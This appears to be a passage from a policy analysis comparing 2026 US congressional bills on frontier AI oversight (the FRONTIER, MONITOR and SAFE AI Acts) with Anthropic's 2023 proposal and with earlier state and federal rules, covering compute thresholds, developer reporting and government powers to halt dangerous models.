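Members of Congress have returned to the idea of stopping dangerous models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 Senate bill had used the same figure to choose models for testing by the Department of Energy.

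According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending to register with a new Commerce Department official. The public registry would list developers instead of training runs. Developers would report on a model's abilities and risks before or at its release, so the government might still not learn of a new model until it was finished.

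The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

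This answers several questions that Anthropic left open. It names the official who can order a halt, sets a standard of evidence and provides for appeals. It also covers models that a developer uses only internally. But the Secretary would need to find that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas under Anthropic's rule a high test score and weak safeguards would be enough to justify a halt.

The July bill would let the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but its summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising it would spare developers whose models had become ordinary. If better training methods made dangerous models possible with less computation, the department might need Congress to lower the threshold.

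Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on several of the same subjects. The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

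Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI supported this kind of licensing, but Anthropic did not request it. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

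Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and a discussion draft followed. The draft resembles Anthropic's threshold rule most closely. The government would set safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. The Secretary of Commerce could block an unacceptably dangerous release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that developers would have to report incidents and could face civil penalties.

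| Measure | Trigger | What developers report, and when | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filing (2023) | 10^26 FLOP for registration; a future capability threshold for a halt | Details of a run before training; notice if a model exceeds the threshold without adequate safeguards | Yes, over deployment |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Ongoing and planned training, security, red-team results | No |
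| SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Model report at release; incidents within 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (2025, as amended) | More than 10^26 operations | Incidents within 72 hours | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties by revenue and spending | Model report before or at release; safety incidents | Yes, by temporary emergency order |
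| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced AI models | Application for approval before release | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Frontier models | Safety frameworks and incidents; government tests before internal or external use | Yes, by blocking release or by emergency order |

SAFE AI would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other inputs it uses to build them. Anthropic's filing had asked only that the government know about large training runs. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest weakness.
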